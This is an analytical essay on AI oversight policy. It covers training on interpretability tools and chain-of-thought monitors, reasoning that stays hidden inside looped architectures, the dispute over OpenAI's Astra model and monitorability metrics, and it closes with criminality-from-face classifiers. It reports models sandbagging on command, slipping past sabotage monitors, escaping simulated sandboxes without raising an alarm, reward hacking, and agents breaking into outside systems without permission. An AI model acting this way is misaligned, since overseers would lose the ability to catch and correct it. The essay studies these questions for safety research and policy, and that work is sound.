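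The purpose of the training matters too. He guesses that training for ordinary product improvements, such as tidier code or a better fit with a user's language and culture, would damage later audits much less than training for safety. Training against reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, serves both purposes and might well damage tools for detecting deception. Other critics worry most about everyday product uses, at least for training on the chain of thought, because companies always have a commercial reason to pursue them.

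Nanda says these are intuitions, and other experts have opposite ones. He is less concerned when a probe's score is used only as a reward. One commenter thought this would be worse, because the damage would be more likely to spread to other probes. Finding out who is right requires running the experiment, which a taboo on the research would prevent.

Even people who accept the taboo disagree about how much it should cover. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he thinks the human brain does something similar. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read that belief and turn it into a reward. Byrnes argues that this can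 work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly rewriting the beliefs it was based on. He later added that things could still go wrong indirectly, and he claims only that the design is not obviously doomed and deserves more study. A rule against all training on internals would exclude this design along with the version he rejects.

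### What a held-out test is worth

A held-out test is valuable because the model was not trained on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts this but still concludes that developers should probably train on some proxies, and maybe many. It suggests deciding which proxies to use for training and which to save for testing.

McGrath proposes the same split for interpretability. Developers could use sparse autoencoders in training, where tools run at every step and so must use little compute. They could save slower, more powerful tools, such as activation oracles, for testing the finished model, which they need to do thoroughly only once. He concedes that all these tools may rely on some of the same assumptions about how models store information, which would limit how independent the test can be.

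An invented example shows when the split would work. Suppose 20% of new models are deceptive and a developer has two interpretability tools. Each catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent. Training with either tool reduces the share of deceptive models to 10%, but that tool then never flags anything.

| What the developer does | Models that pass | Passing models that are deceptive |
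|---|---|---|
| Tests with one tool | 76% | 5.3% |
| Trains with one tool and has no other test | 100% | 10% |
| Trains with one tool and tests with the other | 83% | 2.4% |
| Tests with both tools | 66% | 1.2% |

A developer with only one tool should save it for testing, even though training with it makes models more honest. With two tools, training with one and testing with the other is much safer than relying on a single test. Testing with both is safer still, but it rejects about 34% of models, compared with 17% when one tool is used for training, and replacing a rejected frontier model is expensive.

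The split works only if the second tool still detects deception largely as well after training with the first. If the second tool caught fewer than about 55% of the remaining deceptive models, the developer would do better to train with neither tool and use the first as a test. Researchers could estimate the second tool's catch rate by deliberately making small models deceptive, training them with one tool and testing them with another. Both supporters and opponents of training on internals need this estimate.

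### Removing a concept during training

The best evidence that some uses help comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and co-authors, including Nanda, introduced in 2025 in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. One problem they tackled was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

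The researchers first looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts. They then removed those directions while the model trained. For a single direction v of length 1, the model's activations h become

h − (h · v)v,

which leaves everything in h except the part that points along v. The model has to learn the task without using that concept. With no change to the training data, the method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten, and the model did as well as before on the task it was trained for. The researchers also applied the method successfully to two other tasks.

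This result makes JBlack's condition look too strict, because removing a few directions had a large effect even though the researchers did not understand every part of the model. It also fits Nanda's explanation, because training could still teach the model to write insecure code without making it malicious in general. Nanda says only that the method "seems to somewhat work". A tenfold reduction leaves some misaligned answers, people have to find the right directions first, and better answers don't prove that later audits would still be reliable.

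More recent results are mixed. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a similar method for a model that makes predictions from medical text. Blocking concepts that reflected accidental patterns in the data improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of concepts related to mortality made them worse, so the improvement depended on which concepts were blocked. But the model is small, and medical prediction gives little indication of what would happen with a model that had an incentive to deceive.

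*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, studies a riskier use, in which a lie detector helps to supervise a model's training. When the data used to build the detector differ from the data used to train the model, the detector can wrongly flag more honest answers than people can realistically review. A company that relied on the detector after testing it only on data like those used to build it could be badly misled.

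### Will companies use what researchers find?

Much of the dispute is about what happens after the research. Nanda's best guess is that his opponents think the methods would probably do harm if companies used them, and that research makes companies too likely to use them. In the earlier calculation, r was the chance that research would lead companies to use the methods, and research stopped being worthwhile once r was too high.

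Nanda thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train on internals for now. Their training systems are highly optimised, and he expects that changing them to use internals would be a "massive pain" that companies would accept only for a major gain. Several commenters disagreed. One said the changes would take a few days at most. Another pointed out that a company could run a probe after the model answers and add the result to the reward, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying".

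Whoever is right about the engineering, its inconvenience offers limited protection against companies training on internals. Inconvenience deters them only while the gain is small, and the research is meant to find out whether the gain is large. A study showing that training on internals cured reward hacking would give companies the reason they had lacked to do it.

The commenter who defended held-out tests expects this to happen. The commenter fears that if a method seems to solve reward hacking, and nobody has a detector good enough to show what it has damaged, "the default will just be to use it". Companies would assume that a method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, which the commenter calls a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". The main example is the chain of thought. The commenter says that Anthropic at first simply trained against it, and that OpenAI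 had to write a whole paper to argue that this does damage.

Nanda replied that demonstrating the damage would be easy, and that he would probably ask a junior researcher to do it. But he thinks critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose, or that the tool it breaks is useful and important. The argument over the chain of thought was easier to win, he says, because everyone could see that the chain of thought was useful.

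Nanda's standard is reasonable for deciding whether to stop the research, but too lenient for a frontier training run. The company should have to show that a detector it kept out of training still works, because it has the model and the training records and profits if the method works, while outsiders usually can't examine the internals. McGrath accepts something close to this. He writes that any solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run.

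Some critics doubt that Goodfire's incentives will let it keep to that. One commenter couldn't see how investors would recover more than a billion dollars unless the company helped to train frontier models. Nanda thought frontier companies would be poor customers because there are only about five of them, they could redo the research themselves, and he didn't expect any to pay more than about $25 million. McGrath has also called them unlikely customers, though he wouldn't promise never to sell to them. One critic replied that a frontier company might buy Goodfire itself. The same critic favoured research on how large the effects are, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it.

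The methods are moving closer to frontier training. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said the company had repeated some of its training-data work on open models as large as Kimi K3. It has also begun to apply the approach to reinforcement learning.

### Banning the use but allowing the study

OpenAI had to train a model against a monitor to show that doing so does damage. A taboo strict enough to stop the study would therefore have prevented the best evidence for having the taboo. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said people at the company had speculated about the effect since at least 2023, and he was pleased that OpenAI "actually did the experiments to prove it". Mowshowitz also praised the paper.

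So there is a good case for allowing research on this kind of training and restricting only its use, if companies can keep to such a restriction. Their treatment of the chain of thought gives some idea of how well they do. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls chain-of-thought monitoring a valuable but fragile layer of protection. It recommends that developers prefer, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", so a company that thinks it has a good enough reason can still do so.

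Companies have also broken the norm accidentally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed chains of thought to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. The same thing had happened with Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid such exposure. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking, using a faulty grader in 1.5% of the training trajectories.

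OpenAI investigated the consequences, and Redwood Research's review of that investigation explains why harm is hard to rule out. In one scenario, the grader would lower the reward in only about one in a thousand of the trajectories it graded. The damage would be confined to a single dangerous topic, and the average monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, so outsiders could not check them.

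These cases are evidence that a voluntary norm needs checks, but they are poor evidence for banning research. The Anthropic and OpenAI mistakes came from the companies' own training processes and did not depend on outside researchers publishing anything. Companies may also be less likely to train on internals by accident than on chains of thought. A chain of thought is text that appears alongside the answer, so a company can easily pass it to a grader by mistake, whereas it has to build a probe and connect it to the training system on purpose.

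*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise between banning training on interpretability techniques and leaving companies free to do it. A company could do this only at the end of a model's training, with no capabilities training afterwards. It would have to run its safety evaluations on the version from before this step, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make the old version just as widely available. Outsiders would then always be able to examine a model that hadn't been trained this way.

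The rule would protect the held-out test but would require developers to keep two models in service. It would miss any fault introduced in the last stage of training, because the evaluations would cover only the older model. Developers would also need to test the new model with tools kept out of its training, and a clean result would be convincing only if earlier research had shown that those tools still work after this kind of training.

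## Should architectures that hide a model's reasoning be ruled out?

A company can lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning by building a model that needs to write less of it down, even if the company never trains on the chain of thought. Researchers use the terms "opaque reasoning" and "neuralese" for extended reasoning that happens in a model's internals instead of in readable text. Some of them want companies to rule out every architecture that allows much of it. In September 2026, several accused OpenAI of using such an architecture in its model GPT-6 Astra. Two days later, the company published its measurements of how well people could still monitor the model.

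### How a model reasons in writing

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils, 59 of the pencils are broken, and you ask a language model how many good ones are left. The model splits the question into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the model has written "17 × 24 = 408", it only has to subtract 59. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both the multiplication and the subtraction in a single pass through the layers.

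A model's depth is the number of layers information goes through in one pass, and it limits how long a calculation can run before the model writes something down. An idealised model with 80 layers that each do one step would need 13 passes to solve a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last. It would therefore have to write at least 12 tokens of working along the way.

With recurrent depth, some of the layers run more than once in each pass. If a layers run once and b layers run r times, the depth is

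D = a + r × b.

If the middle 40 of the 80 layers run three times, the depth rises to 40 + 3 × 40 = 160, and the same problem takes 7 passes and 6 tokens of working. If they run 24 times, the depth reaches 1,000, and the model can answer without writing any working. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, and models write far more than the minimum, but a few loops still leave most of a long calculation in the text, while dozens could remove it.

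Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that looping adds depth without adding weights, so developers can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Writing out reasoning also limits how much information a model can pass back to its first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations in the last layer contain thousands of numbers.

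### Two early experiments

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a model's final activations back in as the next input, with no token in between. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on written reasoning and then replaced more and more of the written steps with these "continuous thoughts". On a logic task that required planning, Coconut got 97.0% of the answers right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, it got 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

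In February 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues tested recurrent depth in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, using a model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model looped a block of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after. They varied the number of loops during training, with an average of 32, which gives a depth of 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. Running the finished model with more loops improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks, up to a computing load equivalent to that of a model with 50 billion parameters. So whoever runs such a model can change its depth after training, which complicates any rule about depth.

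These were small models, but Korbak and colleagues already treated hidden reasoning as a threat to monitoring in their July 2025 paper. They asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when making decisions about training and deployment. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. These recommendations don't include a ban. They give developers a duty to measure and explain, but set no threshold for excluding an architecture.

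### The reaction to Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra and that the model would reveal less of its thinking as a result, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. It also said this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

Safety researchers reacted within hours, and the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* collects many of their comments. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was extremely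 concerned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

About four hours after the story broke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 joint paper.

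Several critics became less worried. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the clarification "great news", since the architecture seemed to add only a little hidden reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the same organisation, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now", but urged him to get an industry-wide standard for monitorability set up. A commenter named xuan had argued all along that people were overreacting. In xuan's view, a few loops are much like a few extra layers, and the time to worry would be when a model did the equivalent of about 100 passes before producing a token.

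An informal taboo had forced OpenAI to disclose something useful within an evening. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn "a factor of two" into a number of layers, and they had to take Pachocki's word for the factor itself. Dean Ball of OpenAI complained that people were settling complex technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information, and wanted laws giving independent experts access to the companies' architectural decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, agreed that such audits were needed and expected the shouting on social media to continue until they exist. *Astra is hard to monitor* defends the reaction, arguing that without better information, outsiders can do little better than panic over an apparent breach of a sensible taboo.

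### Is Astra opaque, or only a bad precedent?

The critics made two charges that need different evidence. One is that Astra hides its reasoning, which tests can check because the model exists. If Pachocki's figure is correct, it is evidence against this charge, because a model with twice GPT-4's depth still has to write down most of a long calculation.

The figure is a much weaker response to the objection that Astra sets a precedent. Several of the experts in Kahn's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (2026) were alarmed mainly because other companies might now adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. This was also Greenblatt's biggest worry. A developer that has made two loops work will naturally try four, and each step along the way looks much like the one before.

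Almost any method could lead to something worse, so critics who rely on precedent should have to explain why developers wouldn't stop. They have a fairly good explanation here. Loops are easy to add, they may keep improving performance, and each company loses customers if its rivals add more. But the critics lack evidence of how fast the gains from extra loops run out in a frontier model, and xuan expected very deep loops to be hard to train.

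The alarm can also lead other developers to give up on readable reasoning. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting", in which rivals do this because they wrongly believe OpenAI already has. OpenAI could reduce both worries by stating a maximum depth and letting someone check it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports a clear decline in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "a substantial decrease".

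OpenAI measured how much of the model's misbehaviour each of three monitors caught. One was given only the chain of thought, another only what the model does and says, and a "full-context" monitor was given everything. The full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that its performance stayed close to perfect in some tests but fell steeply in tests of destructive actions and health questions. Monitors given only actions did better than before.

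OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about what its chain of thought should or shouldn't contain. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't hide things in it from a monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI had found that models could barely control their chains of thought. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

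Astra could underperform on a test without getting caught when OpenAI told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that the model could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. When testers gave it a secret mathematics problem to solve on the side, a full-context monitor looking for such problems caught it every time. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do but not how often it would do it on its own.

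Lower monitorability makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Hypothetically, suppose Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 0.9% of Sol's tasks and 0.45% of Astra's. If the monitor also catches 90% of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol. If it catches only 60%, Astra misbehaves in 0.75% of tasks, which is a quarter less often. If it catches 45%, Astra misbehaves as often as Sol. A company that offers fewer flags as evidence of safety should therefore have to show that its monitor hasn't become worse at catching misbehaviour.

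### How much of the decline comes from the architecture?

OpenAI's researchers mostly attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 joint paper and by then at OpenAI, said it came from a jump in capability, not from the architecture or training on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether this is the whole explanation. Astra was well off the trend set by earlier models, nobody seems to have predicted so large a drop, and reinforcement learning had previously reduced controllability but now increased it.

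OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looked for the causes one stage of development at a time, covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It tracked two proxies for monitorability: controllability, and how well a model reasons when it writes nothing down before answering.

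They found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) Lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, so nearly every ordinary improvement tends to strengthen this ability. Some changes in architecture also strengthened it. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

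The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had predicted much of this in May. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight would change, and warned that its foundations were likely to erode. On 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which used its tests of new models to track these foundations. It reports that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

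凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that the institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without written working, and rated each by how long it would take a strong student in mathematics competitions. Earlier models could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes, and Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes. When the institute first tested Astra, it cautioned that the model might have seen similar problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

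In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but didn't read their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, but the results still make it risky to assume that watching actions will be enough if the written reasoning disappears.

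### Would a ban single out the wrong thing?

If ordinary pretraining also hides reasoning, a ban on recurrent depth could leave most of the problem in place. Suppose looping alone made Astra 1.5 times better at reasoning without writing, measured by the length of the problems it could solve. Without loops, it would still have solved problems about 27 minutes long, more than four times the previous best. If looping made it four times better, the figure without loops would be 10 minutes, and a ban would have prevented most of the change. OpenAI's statements suggest something like the smaller effect, but the company changed several things between Sol and Astra, and outsiders can't separate their effects. The most useful experiment would be to train two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and compare how well each reasons without writing.

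A ban would also exclude harmless designs. A model with 20 ordinary layers and 15 layers that run four times each has the same depth as an ordinary 80-layer model. It has fewer weights, so it takes less storage, and nobody has shown that it would be harder to monitor.

However, even though other things, such as better pretraining, also reduce monitorability, it can make sense to restrict loops because they may be easier to give up. Giving up better pretraining would mean giving up most progress in AI, good and bad, whereas giving up loops might only make models somewhat more expensive to run. Loops also have no obvious stopping point, while a developer who wants ten times as many ordinary layers needs ten times as many weights. Supporters of a ban therefore don't need to prove that recurrent depth is the main cause of the decline in monitorability, but they do need to show that avoiding it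 would preserve enough monitorability to outweigh the drawbacks.

As with training on internals, companies could keep such architectures out of frontier models and still let people study them in small ones like the 3.5-billion-parameter model, which put nobody in danger.

### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so companies must not sacrifice scrutiny to gain capability. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents from several companies got into outside systems without permission. The Hugging Face investigation supports their concern. Greenblatt said his team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half as much without them.

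Apart from helping to prevent incidents, readable reasoning helps explain them. A monitor that watches actions may stop an agent from deleting a database, but it won't necessarily show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, obeyed a malicious user or was pursuing its own aim. A court could make the company pay without knowing the cause, but the company couldn't reliably fix the problem. The choice of architecture also affects who holds the evidence. When somebody destroys a document that matters to a case, courts can let the jury assume that its contents were unfavourable to that person. By the same logic, a company that chooses a less readable architecture should bear the burden of explaining any incident that a more readable one would have explained.

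Some people at OpenAI think readable reasoning is the wrong thing to defend. Joshua Achiam called it "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety", and said that any strategy based on keeping it was doomed to fail eventually. He admired the effort to preserve it but thought it was a terrible idea to rally everyone around such a brittle technique. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed and complained that the safety community too often centres on "thought terminating taboos" such as the one on neuralese. Roon thinks it matters only that people can monitor a model somehow, and expects that within a year tools that read a model's internals will be at least as good as those that read its chain of thought.

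Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that "things will break eventually" is no reason to break them now, while they are useful and nothing can replace them. Neel Nanda called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of a slippery slope to many loops was "super bad". Greenblatt thought roon's prediction could come true for a bad reason. If chain-of-thought monitors lost nearly all their value, tools that read a model's internals would become more useful by comparison.

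Given the measurements since, Achiam is probably right that readable reasoning won't last. Pachocki himself wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". That is a reason to build a replacement, but it doesn't settle whether to speed up the loss. Anyone who wants to give up a working safeguard because a better one is coming should first have to show that the better one works. The history of sparse autoencoders and lie detectors suggests that a tool for reading a model's internals can seem promising for years before it proves disappointing.

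### A ban, a limit on depth or a required score

People who want to protect monitorability have at least three rules to choose from, and each gives the parties different things to prove.

| Rule | What its supporters must show | What the developer must show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on recurrent depth | Loops do enough damage, even in small numbers, to outweigh the savings | The model has no loops | Better pretraining and extra ordinary layers |
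| Limit on depth | Monitoring gets much worse beyond the chosen number | The greatest depth at which anyone can run the model | Models that do more with the same depth |
| Required monitorability score | The score predicts whether monitors catch real misbehaviour | Each new model reaches the score | Misbehaviour unlike anything in the tests |

A ban puts the heaviest burden of proof on its supporters, but they only have to meet it once. After that, the ban applies even to a developer with excellent evidence that its looped model is easy to monitor. This drawback is sometimes worth accepting for a rule that everyone understands. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects the principle that no gain could justify less monitorability, but accepts that an absolute legal rule against one technique might be necessary if the technique were too tempting and would otherwise start a race.

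A limit on depth fits the mathematics better because it treats a loop and an extra layer alike. It would exclude a model with a hundred loops but, if Pachocki's figure is right, allow one like Astra. It also addresses the worry about precedent, since developers would know where to stop if the limit were published. But nobody has published data that would justify setting the limit at 200 rather than 400. The same limit would also protect less each year, as better pretraining lets models do more in each pass.

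A required score is aimed at the thing people actually care about. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, proposes a measure called g-mean², which is

(share of misbehaviour caught) × (share of innocent behaviour cleared).

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent behaviour scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Because the score depends on the monitor as well as the model, a rule would have to specify the monitor. Otherwise, a developer could pass by buying a better one, which might be fine if the developer then used it on every customer's tasks. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the work, but developers can also tune their models to the public test.

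Meeting a high standard takes considerable evidence. To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 99% of misbehaviour, a tester needs 299 independent cases with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Even then, the result holds only for misbehaviour like that in the tests. An average score can also hide a serious weakness in one area, and Astra's uneven results show that this is a practical concern.

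What could a developer do with a model that failed? Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that training can raise monitorability. In one method, they rewarded a model when its chain of thought helped a monitor judge its output correctly. The other method needs no correct answers to learn from. It rewards the model for increasing

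I = H(output given the prompt) − H(output given the prompt and the chain of thought),

where H measures uncertainty. If the prompt leaves it equally likely that the model will cheat or not, and the chain of thought settles the question, then I is 1 bit. Both methods made monitors significantly more accurate in several environments, and the written reasoning didn't degenerate even when the researchers trained against a monitor.

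This makes a required score more reasonable, because developers could try something other than changing the architecture. But the results also show that a high I is not enough, since the text may contain the information in a form the monitor can't use. A developer that trained with one monitor would have to pass the test with a different one, for the same reason that a probe used in training makes a poor final check.

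OpenAI has accepted the idea of a limit without specifying one. It writes in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Without a number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a future model has crossed the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, has called for companies to agree on shared bounds.

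A combination of rules would probably work better than any one of them alone. Developers could build models of any design up to a published depth without permission. For deeper models, they would have to reach a required score in tests that somebody else ran. They could use any monitor in those tests, including one that reads the model's internals, as long as they also used it after release. This would put the burden of proof on developers only where there is a specific reason for suspicion. It would also let roon win the argument by producing the tools. Below the depth limit, developers would still have to publish their scores, as the 2025 joint paper asked, because depth is only one cause of the decline.

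Such a rule has to specify what happens when the tests are unfinished. UK AISI had limited time with Astra before its release and couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would work when the model acts as an agent. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the regulator would allow such a release, while one that puts it on the developer would block it until the tests were finished. The developer would then have a strong reason to give the testers enough time.

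## Can a research aim be ruled out as wrong in itself?

Some critics of AI research object to a project's aim or starting assumption, and want to exclude it without waiting for evidence that it fails or does damage. For example, no monitorability score would satisfy someone who thinks that a system shouldn't exist at all. But an objection that sounds purely moral can depend on a factual claim, and then somebody has to bear the burden of proving that claim. One way to check whether it does is to ask if the critics would drop the objection if the facts turned out differently.

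### The 2020 letter about criminal faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced in a press release that its researchers had software that could tell from a photograph of a face whether the person was a criminal, with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias". The release said that Springer would publish the paper on the software. The university withdrew the release after harsh criticism and later reissued it unchanged, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. A group of academics, now the Coalition for Critical Technology, responded with an open letter. They demanded that Springer retract the paper, condemn such methods and promise not to publish similar studies, according to Vice's *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime*.

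The letter calls the scientific premises unsound and says numerous studies have debunked them. It also argues that the legal system treats people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, which distorts the records. Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, told Vice that nobody could build an unbiased predictor of criminality from such data.

Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. Its series editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it. The reasons were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers objected to the aim, the premise or the statistics.

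A similar paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy, did appear in a journal in 2020. They later withdrew it, explaining in *Retraction to: J Big Data (2020) 7:2* that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee. They did not say whether the result was wrong.

### Accuracy on a meaningless label

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) explain in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* why Hashemi and Hall's 97% accuracy is poor evidence. All of the "criminal" photographs came from one collection of printed mugshots, and all the others came from five different collections, so the classifier could have learned to distinguish the collections rather than the faces. Similarly, if every criminal in a dataset wore a black hat and everyone else wore a white one, a classifier could score 100% using only hat color.

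To demonstrate the problem, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate mugshots from a collection of ordinary photographs. It scored 95.86%, but it had learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from. When they tried it on 689 photographs from a third collection, few if any of which showed people with convictions, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

In *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), the researchers asked two image models to make AI-generated faces look "gay" or "straight", then trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart. The classifiers were right 83–88% of the time, but did little better than chance at separating two sets made with the same label. Because the people pictured don't exist, there was no sexual orientation to detect, and the classifiers can only have learned how the image models draw the two labels. Both image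 models had consistently refused to guess a person's orientation from a single photograph.

A label can also accurately record the wrong thing, such as who was arrested instead of who committed an offence. Suppose a town has two districts of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each commit the same offence. The police patrol mainly in the south, so they arrest 80 offenders there and only 8 in the north. Suppose also that a classifier can tell from a photograph where someone lives, and it labels every southerner a criminal. It identifies 91% of the people arrested, and is right 71% of the time in a test with equal numbers of arrested and unarrested people. But it is right only 50% of the time at telling offenders from everyone else, which is no better than chance, and more photographs from the same police force would not improve that.

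In 2016, Wu and Zhang reported almost 90% accuracy at telling criminals from non-criminals in photographs of more than 1,800 Chinese men. They had expected to refute physiognomy, the old belief that faces reveal character, and wrote in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) that low accuracy would have done so. But high accuracy could have other causes. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, points out that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling in their pictures, which came from websites, while the criminals were not smiling in their official ID photographs.

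Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, though not for subtler expressions. They had also given the faces random labels and found that the classifiers could no longer separate them. This is a good check for overfitting, in which a classifier memorises its examples, but it can't show whether the original labels measured the wrong thing. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight".

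### Is the premise false, or only unproved?

Bowyer and colleagues' deeper objection is that no correct label exists. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before the person ever thinks of committing a crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. The developer has to decide which of them show a criminal.

| Photographs labelled "criminal" | What the developer must believe |
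|---|---|
| A to E | Some people are born criminals, and their faces show it |
| B to E | Deciding to commit a crime changes the face |
| C to E | Committing the crime changes the face |
| D and E | Being convicted changes the face |

Whether someone is a criminal also depends on which laws apply. US federal law prohibits marijuana while many states allow it, so the same person, with the same face, can be a criminal under federal law but not under state law.

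This argument needs no experiment and is convincing against the idea that criminality is a trait a face could display. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that courts are more likely to convict people with certain faces. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries more often convict unattractive defendants, so a classifier might learn who looks "convictable". Someone might want to study that to expose unfair trials, and a ban on the whole topic could stop them.

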